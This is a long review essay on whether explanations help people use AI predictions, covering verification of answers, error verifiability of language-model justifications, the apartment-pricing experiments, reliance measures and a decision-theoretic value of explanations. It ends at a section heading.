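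Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only "yes" must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in a few seconds whether it goes through a wall. They can then accept the answers that pass and solve only the remaining mazes themselves. The person and the AI together can therefore outperform the person alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person on average.

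Computer scientists study many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection.

Verification can be partial. A drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save most of the work. Verification can also be one-sided, since a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

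Whether people can spot an error also depends on the question the AI is answering. Suppose the AI says which of three exits is closest and draws a route to that exit. Fok and Weld predict that this won't help, because the person can't compare the route with routes to the other exits, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Even then, the person could check only that the routes are valid and which one is shortest, and would have to trust the AI that there is no shorter route to any of the exits.

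Highlighting part of a text can help people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. When someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If the person asks whether a film review is positive, the AI might answer "positive" and highlight praise for the special effects, even though the review later calls the film terrible. To discover the mistake, the person has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

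Fok and Weld compared the thesis with 29 tasks from published experiments:

| | Person and AI beat both alone | They did so even without explanations | They did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allows verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Explanation does not** | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes include solving mazes and answering trivia questions. The 21 failures include predicting reoffending, detecting fake reviews and pricing apartments. The middle column contains Bansal and colleagues' review and logic tasks and an image-classification task, where predictions and confidence figures alone had been enough.

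This pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results of the experiments were known. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they decided that written arguments for answers to logic questions don't allow verification, although a careful reader can check an argument for mistakes. If explanations are classified by whether people succeeded in using them for verification, no experiment could disprove the thesis.

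The tasks differ in their answers as well as their explanations. Mazes and trivia questions have definite answers that people can recognise, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The table therefore can't show whether a better explanation would have helped with a given task. Testing that would require comparing verifiable and unverifiable explanations of the same predictions.

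Later evidence on heat maps is at least consistent with the thesis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not significant.

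### Plausible mistakes, bad reasons and chance

Most explanations show how a model reached its prediction. Fok and Weld say people can sometimes catch errors by looking for bad reasoning in an explanation. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, for example, a radiologist should worry. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why looking for bad reasoning usually fails.

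One reason people miss errors is that a wrong prediction can still be plausible, and its explanation looks bad only when the mistake is unusually bad. The film review, for example, did contain strong praise, so the highlighted words gave the reader no reason to doubt the prediction.

Predictions can also be right for the wrong reason. A model may predict cancer because of a mark outside the lung, and the patient may have cancer anyway. A radiologist who treats the bad reason as proof of a wrong answer will sometimes reject a correct diagnosis, which is a false alarm. A radiologist who avoids that mistake still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

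Chance also limits error detection. In Fok and Weld's example, two loan applicants have identical details, but one repays and the other defaults. An explanation drawn from those details will be the same for both, so no reader could use it to flag only the wrong prediction. Within a group of such applicants, d′ can't be above zero on average. Readers can at most check whether the estimated risk is reasonable.

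The thesis implies that explanations will do little good in all of these cases, so the cases are not evidence against it. But they show that, if the thesis is right, explanations help only in a narrow range of situations. Many of the decisions for which people want explanations, such as lending, bail and medical prognosis, concern events that haven't happened yet.

### Errors in language models' answers

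Readers can check some of the written reasons language models give for their answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call *error verifiability*.

Raters who accepted everything an accurate model says would score well on a count of correct verdicts. The researchers therefore sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the justification. For each group, they calculated the share of verdicts that were correct once raters saw the justification, then averaged the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer scores 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the two groups of wrong ones, for a balanced score of 50%.

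This average doesn't separate detection from threshold as fully as d′ does. OECS gives the example of two people who both have a d′ of 2. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. Averaging their success on the two kinds of item gives 84% for the first person and 74% for the second. The average can therefore rise or fall because raters have become more or less suspicious.

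The researchers tested seven models on mathematics and factual questions, with three smaller AI models as raters. They chose the raters' settings by comparing the raters' judgements with those of 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgements of each kind, that drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. Agreement between the AI raters and the students was moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the comparison covered only mathematics.

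More accurate models tended to have less verifiable answers. Here are two of the models on grade-school arithmetic problems:

| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers that were right** | 75.4% | 95.9% |
| *Correct verdicts with the justification:* | | |
| **Wrong answers raters had missed** | 46.9% | 7.3% |
| **Wrong answers raters had caught** | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| **Right answers raters had doubted** | 88.6% | 95.0% |
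| **Right answers raters had accepted** | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| **Balanced score** | 76.0% | 56.9% |

After reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications, raters accepted nearly all of its answers, including most of the wrong ones they had caught when they saw the answers alone. However, the raters had an advantage when they saw only the answers, because they could reason briefly before judging them but had to judge answers with justifications immediately. Zhu and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the students' judgements.

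A strong model also makes few mistakes, probably on the hardest questions, so its mistakes may be harder to catch even if its writing is no more persuasive. The pattern had exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which was right about 90% of the time on the competition-level problems and still had the highest balanced score of the seven.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of one model. When Tulu3.1-8B went through preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses people like, its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. Raters' success on the wrong answers they had previously missed fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hid the mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may also have been subtler.

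The researchers then kept each answer fixed and rewrote only its justification. Numbered steps, a more formal style and shorter text gave mixed results, and all three lowered the balanced score on arithmetic for every model tested. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. Making every answer sound uncertain usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence was often a poor indicator of whether they were wrong.

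Two methods did help, both by adding information:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares the answer with several other attempts at the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised the balanced score by 2.4 to 8.3 points on mathematics but had no consistent effect on factual questions.
- **Oracle-rephrase** has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification and insert a note beside any that is false or impossible to verify. It raised the score by 2.6 to 8.6 points on factual questions.

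Readers caught more errors when a stronger model had labelled the false claims, while restyling the same reasons to make them clearer did little. This supports Fok and Weld, since the labels gave readers evidence about whether the reasons were true. The improvement is unsurprising, though, and someone with access to the stronger model might do better to ask it the original question.

### Explanations that draw on what people know

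The thesis is vulnerable because it says that explanations help *only* through verification. An explanation might instead help by directing people to something they already know, without revealing whether the answer is right.

Suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default, and the explanation attributes the prediction mostly to three missed payments last spring. The loan officer remembers that a computer fault that spring recorded many payments as missed when customers had made them. The officer still can't verify the prediction, since nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay, but now has a good reason to rely on it less. Without the explanation, the officer might never have connected the fault with this applicant.

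Fok and Weld regard verification as a matter of degree, so they could answer that this is a weak form of it. But the officer has learned only that one reason for the answer is bad, not whether the answer is correct. If anything that changes the odds of the answer being correct counts as verification, the thesis becomes the much less controversial claim that explanations help when they carry relevant information. Decision theory offers a way to calculate the value of such information.

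Fok and Weld also discuss an earlier version of the reply, in which people compare an explanation with their own intuitions about a task. For example, a radiologist knows where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like, and can notice when a model attends to something else. Fok and Weld accept that this was a major reason for giving people explanations, but say that such comparisons haven't produced complementary performance on most tasks. People may take agreement with their intuitions as confirmation and explain away any disagreement.

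There is some evidence that explanations can help people detect errors by prompting them to compare an explanation with what they expected. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants tended to assume that an AI would classify images correctly. Explanations helped them predict its classification when it was wrong, but not when it was right, which suggests that explanations of mistakes can look noticeably odd.

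*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied people who saw the words that a model used to detect fake reviews. When participants saw only the words, they ignored them or made up reasons, often wrong, for why the model used them. When they also read descriptions of patterns that might explain the words, they compared the model's reasoning with their own and relied on its predictions more selectively.

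They also tended to accept explanations that matched their own rules of thumb. That helps them detect errors only if the rules are good, and people who judge fake reviews without help are often barely better than chance. The loan officer's knowledge of the computer fault is useful because it is true and the model lacks it. An officer who believed that people with untidy handwriting don't repay loans could check the explanation against that belief just as carefully and be no better at telling which predictions were wrong.

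## Experiments in which the measures disagree

To find out whether people who can predict a model also know when to follow it and notice its mistakes, researchers have to measure these outcomes on the same people using the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did so in their study of apartment prices, which included four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

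### Four presentations of the same prices

In the first experiment, 1,250 American crowd workers estimated what apartments had sold for. Four groups had help from a model, which used either two features or eight and either displayed its weights or hid them. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers built the two models to give the same prices for ordinary apartments after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups with a model therefore came from how it was presented.

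Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each. They then saw new apartments. For each one, they guessed the model's price, saw what it really was, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. These are the average distances for ten ordinary apartments:

| | From guess to model's price | From own estimate to model's price | From own estimate to sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
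| **Two features, visible** | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| **Eight features, visible** | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| **Two features, hidden** | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| **Eight features, hidden** | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| **No model** | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column shows simulatability, on which the visible two-feature model clearly succeeded. People's guesses of its prices were 45% closer than their guesses of the hidden eight-feature model's prices. But they followed the visible model no more closely than the hidden one, and their own estimates were no more accurate.

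The apartment data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published imply that someone who copied the model's displayed price every time would have been off by about $165,000 on average, much less than any group of participants. Even participants who knew how the model worked made its prices less accurate by adjusting them.

Displaying the weights didn't always help people predict the model's output either. With eight features, people who saw the weights guessed it less accurately than people who didn't. Of the four groups with a model, those who saw eight weights also did worst in the other two columns, although the loss in final accuracy was only about 1% of the average sale price.

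People said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results, except that the difference in confidence disappeared.

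### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It ignores the number of bedrooms, so it overvalues a small apartment with too many bathrooms. The researchers invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

All four groups with a model saw a price of $1.5 million. The apartment came at the end of the sequence so that noticing the mistake wouldn't change how people treated the ordinary apartments.

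People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its price for this apartment than people who couldn't see them. Their average estimates were $1.48 million with two features and $1.38 million with eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for people who couldn't see the weights. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment. Seeing the weights should have helped, because they show exactly what the model adds for a third bathroom, and the researchers had used them to design the apartment.

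Since the apartment never existed, it had no true price, and the researchers could only measure how far people's estimates were from the model's. They also used a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The models priced it at about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People who could see the model's weights deviated from these prices about as much as everyone else, but their estimates of the sale price were significantly worse.

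These two results are compatible because the distance between a person's estimate and the model's price doesn't show which is higher. If the model's price is $1.2 million, estimates of $1.0 million and $1.4 million are equally far from it, but only the lower one corrects the mistake. In their last experiment, the researchers recorded whether people's estimates were above or below the model's price.

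### Anchoring or overload

The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate all twelve apartment prices before mentioning a model. This was necessary because, in a pilot, learning how the model worked had changed people's own estimates. Those who saw the visible two-feature model gave first estimates close to its prices before seeing those prices, apparently because they had picked up its weights from earlier apartments.

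When people then saw the model and revised their estimates, seeing its weights again made no difference to how closely they followed it on ordinary apartments. Telling them that the prices came from a human expert made no difference either. But people who saw the weights were no longer worse than others at correcting the model's large mistakes.

One of the two reasons the researchers suggested for the change was *anchoring*, in which people's estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, the screen still showed people's guess at the model's price when they gave their own estimate. People who could work out the model's price had a high number in front of them, while the others had guessed lower, perhaps because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed people's own first estimate instead.

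The other was *information overload*. Weights and arithmetic may put so much detail on the screen that people miss the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at every apartment without that detail.

A fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. It left out the step in which people guessed the model's price, so that guess could no longer act as an anchor. Half of the participants saw a red message on the unusual apartments, pointing out the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The researchers added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in just 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

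| | Visible weights | Hidden weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **726 sq ft, no warning** | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $110,000 |
| **726 sq ft, warning** | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | none |
| **350 sq ft, no warning** | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $110,000 |
| **350 sq ft, warning** | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | $50,000 |

Without a warning, people with visible weights again corrected the model less. For the larger apartment, the difference was $110,000, almost the same as the $120,000 between the two-feature groups in the first experiment. Removing the guess changed little, so anchoring on it can't be the main explanation. The model's price may still have pulled everyone's estimates upwards.

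Overload fits the results better. The warning removed the difference for one apartment and halved it for the other, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the warning also included instructions on what to do, which could have helped even if nothing had distracted people.

If overload were the cause, eight visible weights should also do more harm than two. In the first experiment, people who saw eight weights moved further, on average, from the mistaken price than those who saw two. That difference could also be chance, but it doesn't support the prediction. Perhaps people found the price convincing because they could check the sum, even though one of its weights was the problem. The researchers didn't record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so these possibilities remain open.

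### One distance with two meanings

The researchers measured following and error correction with the same quantity:

distance = |model's price − person's own estimate|

They counted a small distance from the model's prediction as good on ordinary apartments, where it meant following a useful model, and a large distance as good on unusual ones, where it meant correcting a mistake. Someone who took $200,000 off every price would score badly on following the model and well on correcting its mistakes, without having noticed anything about any apartment. An interface that moved everyone's estimates closer to the model's would improve the first score and worsen the second.

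In the first experiment, visible weights seem to have made people a little worse at choosing when to depart from the model's price. On ordinary apartments, people who could see the model's weights stayed slightly further from its price than people who couldn't, by $11,000 to $13,000, a small difference but probably not chance. On the apartment with three bathrooms, they stayed closer. A general change in willingness to follow the model could also make the two measures disagree, but it would have moved both distances in the same direction.

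The division into ordinary and unusual apartments is also only a rough guide to when people should follow the model. One ordinary apartment with a displayed price of $2.0 million sold for $2.53 million, so a participant who estimated well above the model's prediction was right to do so.

The main finding about error correction comes from tests with apartments that the researchers invented, and the participants were laypeople using a simple formula in one neighbourhood. An experienced estate agent might look at the weight the formula gives to bathrooms and know immediately when it would fail. The study is strong evidence against assuming that a readable model helps people catch mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it usually makes mistakes harder to catch.

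### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people the same kinds of explanation for two tasks. Some people predicted what an AI would say, while others used its advice to make their own decisions.

Each question showed a plate of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on 6 of the 24 plates. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four example plates revealed the error. In another case, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon for a plate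 of apples and beets.

The analysis covered 183 people who predicted the AI's answers and 65 who made their own decisions with both kinds of explanation:

| | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| **Correct predictions** | 64% | 64% |
| **Trust, out of 5** | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| *Making their own decision* | | |
| **Correct when the AI was right** | 78% | 81% |
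| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 63% | 48% |
| **Trust, out of 5** | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction test showed no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. When people made their own decisions, example plates helped them override many more of the AI's mistakes than ingredient lists did. Yet 65% of them said they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists, and 68% found that version more helpful. A designer who chose the explanation people trusted more would therefore have chosen ingredient lists, which left more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

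Each question had only two answers, so people with example plates must have rejected 63% of the AI's wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. With ingredient lists, the rates were 48% and 19%. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 for the plates and 0.8 for the lists, so the plates seem to have improved error detection, not just made people more suspicious. Overall accuracy differed little, at about 74% with plates and 73% with lists, because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.

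Participants may have scored equally with both kinds of explanation on the prediction test because they learned little about the AI from either. They also saw the true fat content of each plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer. They scored only 64%. When the explanation contained a mistake, they predicted the AI's answer only about 40% of the time.

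Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer from its explanation must read it, but someone deciding about a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the advice. People doing the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding. Those making decisions may therefore have ignored the lists more often, and perhaps taken the lists' difficulty as a sign that the AI was competent.

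In a further study, 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as did most people in the prediction task, whereas most of those who had made decisions in silence did not. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay attention to the explanations.

This is plausible, but the difference in rated effort was only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured effort only in the prediction task. A better test would require some people to study the explanation before deciding and leave others free to ignore it. The researchers repeated both main experiments and got the same main results, although each participant saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation.

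### How each outcome can occur without the others

Simple examples show that the outcomes don't have to go together, however good the experiment:

| Present | Absent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulatability** | **Error detection** | A newcomer to New York can calculate the apartment model's price but has no idea what apartments sell for. |
| **Simulatability** | **Appropriate reliance** | An estate agent can do the same calculation but is too proud to follow a model that is usually more accurate than they are. |
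| **Error detection** | **Simulatability** | An AI suggests the combination to a safe. The owner can try it and see, but can't guess what the AI would suggest for another safe. |
| **Error detection** | **Appropriate reliance** | A clerk can tell which loan predictions are wrong but accepts them all, because every override means an hour of paperwork. |
| **Appropriate reliance** | **Simulatability** | A hiker sensibly packs a raincoat when the forecast is for rain but couldn't have guessed what the forecast would be. |
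| **Appropriate reliance** | **Error detection** | A visitor to a strange city follows a navigation app, which knows the way far better than they do, but wouldn't notice a wrong turn. |

The safe works like the maze with its route drawn in, since checking an answer doesn't require knowing how the AI found it.

The visitor's reliance is appropriate given what they could expect in advance, but not when graded by outcomes. Perfect outcome-graded reliance requires people to detect the AI's errors, or at least to follow a rule that someone else worked out. Outcome-graded reliance and error detection are therefore closely related, unless something like the clerk's paperwork stops people from acting on what they notice. People don't need to detect errors to follow an AI at the ideal *rate*, since they can do so and still follow it in the wrong cases.

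These examples don't show how often the outcomes disagree. If people who could predict a model also nearly always caught its mistakes, simulatability would be a useful substitute for tests that are harder to run.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer experiments have measured more than one outcome, and most have found some disagreement between them. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested models that identify concepts people can name before giving an answer. For example, a model for skin disease first decides whether an image shows scales. Twelve doctors and trainees diagnosed skin conditions with one such model, while 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with another. Among the blackjack players, concept explanations increased agreement with the model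 but didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The study couldn't make this comparison for the doctors because they all saw the concepts.

Furby and colleagues took frequent agreement as a sign that people trusted the model, and found that this trust was sometimes misplaced. If they had measured only agreement, the explanations would have looked successful.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports a result closer to that of the apartment study. In that 2025 experiment, people who could see how a prediction model worked had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for people who couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups generally struggled to improve on the model's predictions.

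A language model's explanation can save people time while making errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to help people check AI-generated answers against a document. Some participants had only the document, while others also saw relevant passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy, so they would look about equally good by those measures alone. But explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss more of its errors. Passages made people rely on it less, with some tendency to reject answers they should have accepted.

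*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who had no way to check the AI's answers. Seeing either the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Only a format called dual explanation improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The outcomes can also improve together. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law-school admission questions with different kinds of help:

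| | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| **Prediction with probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| **Explanation by an expert** | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| **Explanation by a language model** | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Explanations written by a language model did best on both measures, and participants also rated them most favourably. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues used the same type of question and did not find an improvement on both measures. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

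Simulatability and better behaviour also went together in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues equipped a real car with a system that explained its driving using concepts people understand. The explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict what the car would do and adjust their own behaviour.

This makes sense, because anticipating what the car will do is a large part of a safety driver's job. A driver who knows that the car is about to brake for no reason can prepare to take over. Someone pricing an apartment gains much less from predicting the model's price, which is about to appear on the screen anyway. Simulatability is probably a good guide to usefulness in jobs like the driver's, where a person has to act before seeing what the machine does.

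Studies also use the same name for different measures. *Quality Without Usefulness* describes one experiment as a test of forward simulatability, but in it two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose which of four ranges contained a forecasting model's error in predicting a household's electricity use. This task is closer to error detection than to predicting the forecast. The language models were right 41.7% of the time when they had feature weights and accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation.

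Since 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the same range, a judge that always chose that range would have scored 48%. The explanations didn't help, but judges that scored below 48% may not have been able to use even a good explanation. In another experiment, written explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, apparently by making abnormal inputs sound reasonable.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

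Measuring several outcomes on people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to know whether AI models could replace human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests this on five published studies of explanations. It gave 14 AI models adapted versions of the tasks that people had done, then checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

They compared rankings because a model might get every score wrong and still put the explanations in the right order. In one of the human studies, for example, people taught with one kind of explanation scored 63.6% on a later test, and people taught with another scored 61.4%. A model that scored 20 points too high with both would preserve the order, as would any model whose errors on the two differed by less than the 2.2-point gap.

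The measure of agreement, Spearman's ρ, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the 14 models, it was:

| What the explanation was for | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| **Getting people interested in a film** | 0.76 |
| **Teaching people something** | 0.71 |
| **Helping people rely on an AI appropriately** | 0.67 |
| **Helping people improve a model** | 0.57 |
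| **Suggesting what a rejected loan applicant could change** | 0.51 |

The result for reliance comes from the task of predicting people's incomes. People did best when the AI's advice came with similar examples, second best with no AI, and worst when the advice came with highlighted features. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this order, but only four matched it exactly. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those give a rank correlation (ρ) of at least 0.5, so a positive score is weak evidence about any one model. Nine models scored exactly 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions and may have ranked similar examples below no AI.

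The researchers also tried a text version of the reliance task but left it out of their main results because the models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their performance.

A model that matches people on one outcome may not match them on another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the human order exactly for reliance and teaching, but both scored −0.5 for improving a model, where the estimates were very uncertain.

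In the paper, "reliance" means the accuracy of final decisions. The researchers didn't compare how often people and models followed right and wrong advice, so the results don't show whether models standing in for people would reproduce the disagreements between measures found in experiments with people.

There is some reason to doubt it. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, explanations that do equally well in a prediction test can differ in real use because people skip the ones that take effort to read. A language model receives the whole explanation as input and is under no time pressure, so it may behave more like someone told to study the explanation than like someone free to ignore it. The researchers recommend using stand-ins to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. They expect the rankings to be most reliable when the explanations are very different.

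## Decision performance as the criterion

If people want explanations to help them make better decisions, researchers could score those decisions instead of reliance. An explanation would succeed if people who see it decide better than people who don't, however they reach their decisions. Guo and colleagues develop this proposal in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Two of the paper's three authors, Guo and Hullman, also worked on the framework that separates reliance loss from discrimination loss.

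Scoring decisions avoids several difficulties of measuring reliance. Researchers don't have to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, a step that may change how people treat the AI's answer. They don't have to decide whether someone who independently makes the same mistake as the AI has over-relied on it. They can also score a price estimate as easily as a yes-or-no answer. But they have to say exactly what decision people are making and what counts as making it well.

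### The parts of a decision problem

Guo and colleagues take their definitions from statistical decision theory. These are the parts of a decision problem, with their biopsy example:

| Part | Meaning | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | The unknown fact that determines how good each choice is | Whether the patient has the disease |
| **Actions** | The available choices | Order a biopsy or don't |
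| **Signals** | What the person can see before choosing | The patient's details and X-ray, the model's risk score, any explanation |
| **Scoring rule** | The points for each action in each state | 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for no biopsy |

Researchers also need to know how often each combination of signals and state occurs.

Not ordering a biopsy gets the same score whether or not the patient is ill. The physician should therefore order one whenever the probability of disease exceeds that score, which Guo and colleagues set at 0.5.

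Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A physician who knows nothing else should order no biopsies, for 50 points, because testing everyone would earn only 40. Now suppose that 50 of the patients have a shadow on their X-ray. Of these, 35 have the disease, compared with 5 of the 50 patients without a shadow. Testing only the patients with a shadow earns 35 points for the disease it finds and 25 points for the patients left alone, or 60 in total. The X-rays are therefore worth 10 points per 100 patients, or 0.10 per patient. This is their *value of information*:

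value of information = best expected score with the signals − best expected score without them

Guo and colleagues estimated this value for heart dysfunction, using real hospital records and chest X-rays. Making the best use of the records raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score a physician could expect without looking at them.

Participants in an experiment need to understand the problem too. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman described a review of 35 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with an AI's help. Only 6 of the studies gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in theory. Researchers also often gave participants one scoring rule and analysed the results with another. For example, a participant who thinks a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy will order many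 biopsies, and these sensible choices will look like errors if the researchers count both mistakes equally.

### Three values of an explanation

The framework assigns three values to an explanation, and researchers can estimate them in order before deciding whether to continue.

The *theoretic value* is the most anyone could gain by making full use of the details of each case, which is 10 points per 100 patients in the example. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, even perfect use of each patient's details would hardly improve decisions, so there is little point in testing explanations on that task.

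The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that people's decisions don't already capture. Suppose physicians who see the X-ray and the risk score order biopsies for 40 of the patients with a shadow and 10 of those without, and find disease in 29. They earn 29 points for these patients and 25 for the rest, a total of 54. An explanation could add at most 6 points.

Guo and colleagues compare the best possible score with the score an ideal reasoner could get from the physicians' decisions alone. If physicians always chose wrongly, this reasoner would do the opposite and score perfectly. The measure therefore captures how much information is missing from people's decisions, which may not match how many mistakes they make.

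The *behavioural value* is the improvement researchers measure when they show the explanation to some people and not to others. Suppose the explanation leads physicians to test 45 patients with a shadow and 5 without, and that they find disease in 32 of them. Their score rises to 57.

| | Points per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| **Best score without looking at individual patients** | 50 |
| **Physicians without the explanation** | 54 |
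| **Physicians with the explanation** | 57 |
| **Best use of the X-rays** | 60 |

A gain of 3 points is half of the improvement that was available. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would report only the 3 points, and readers couldn't tell whether the gain was small because the explanation was weak or because the physicians were already doing nearly as well as possible.

In a summary of the paper for non-specialists, Guo and colleagues restate the three values as questions. Does the task contain useful information that an explanation could bring out? Do people already use that information? Do their decisions improve when they see the explanation?

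Guo and colleagues' biopsy example covers only the first two questions. A rule-based program derived the "human" decisions from radiology reports, and no physician saw an explanation. The patient records contained a lot of useful information that these decisions did not reflect, but the explanations conveyed little of it on their own. To be useful, they would have to help physicians get more of this information from the records.

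### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because of a result that Guo and colleagues prove. If an explanation is computed from the features of a case and the model's prediction, it adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

best score with features, prediction and explanation = best score with features and prediction

A fixed procedure turns the features and the prediction into an explanation, so an ideal reasoner who knows both can work it out in advance. Seeing the explanation therefore doesn't change the probability of disease, the best action or its expected score. In the same way, someone who knows a patient's height and weight, and can do the arithmetic, learns nothing from being told the patient's body mass index.

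The argument also applies to the prediction. If the reasoner can see everything that the model used, the prediction adds nothing.

Physicians learn from good predictions because they know less than the ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner already knows the true probability of disease for every combination of features, including whatever the model learned from thousands of patients. A brilliant logician with no medical experience would lack this knowledge and would still learn a great deal from the model's risk score.

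Guo and colleagues say that offering people explanations assumes they are irrational. This slightly overstates the point, because people may also reason well from too little experience. But the result shows that explanations of this kind can help only people who fail to extract all the information in a case.

An explanation could help a physician who takes in only a blurred version of an X-ray, or one who knows the odds but still fails to choose the best action. But a person who doesn't know how X-rays or the AI's predictions relate to disease would have no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. That person needs direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

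The result doesn't cover explanations that bring in information from elsewhere. When a language model links to a web page that supports its answer, the page may contain facts that are in neither the question nor the answer, so even an ideal reasoner could learn from it.

### Better decisions without choosing whom to follow

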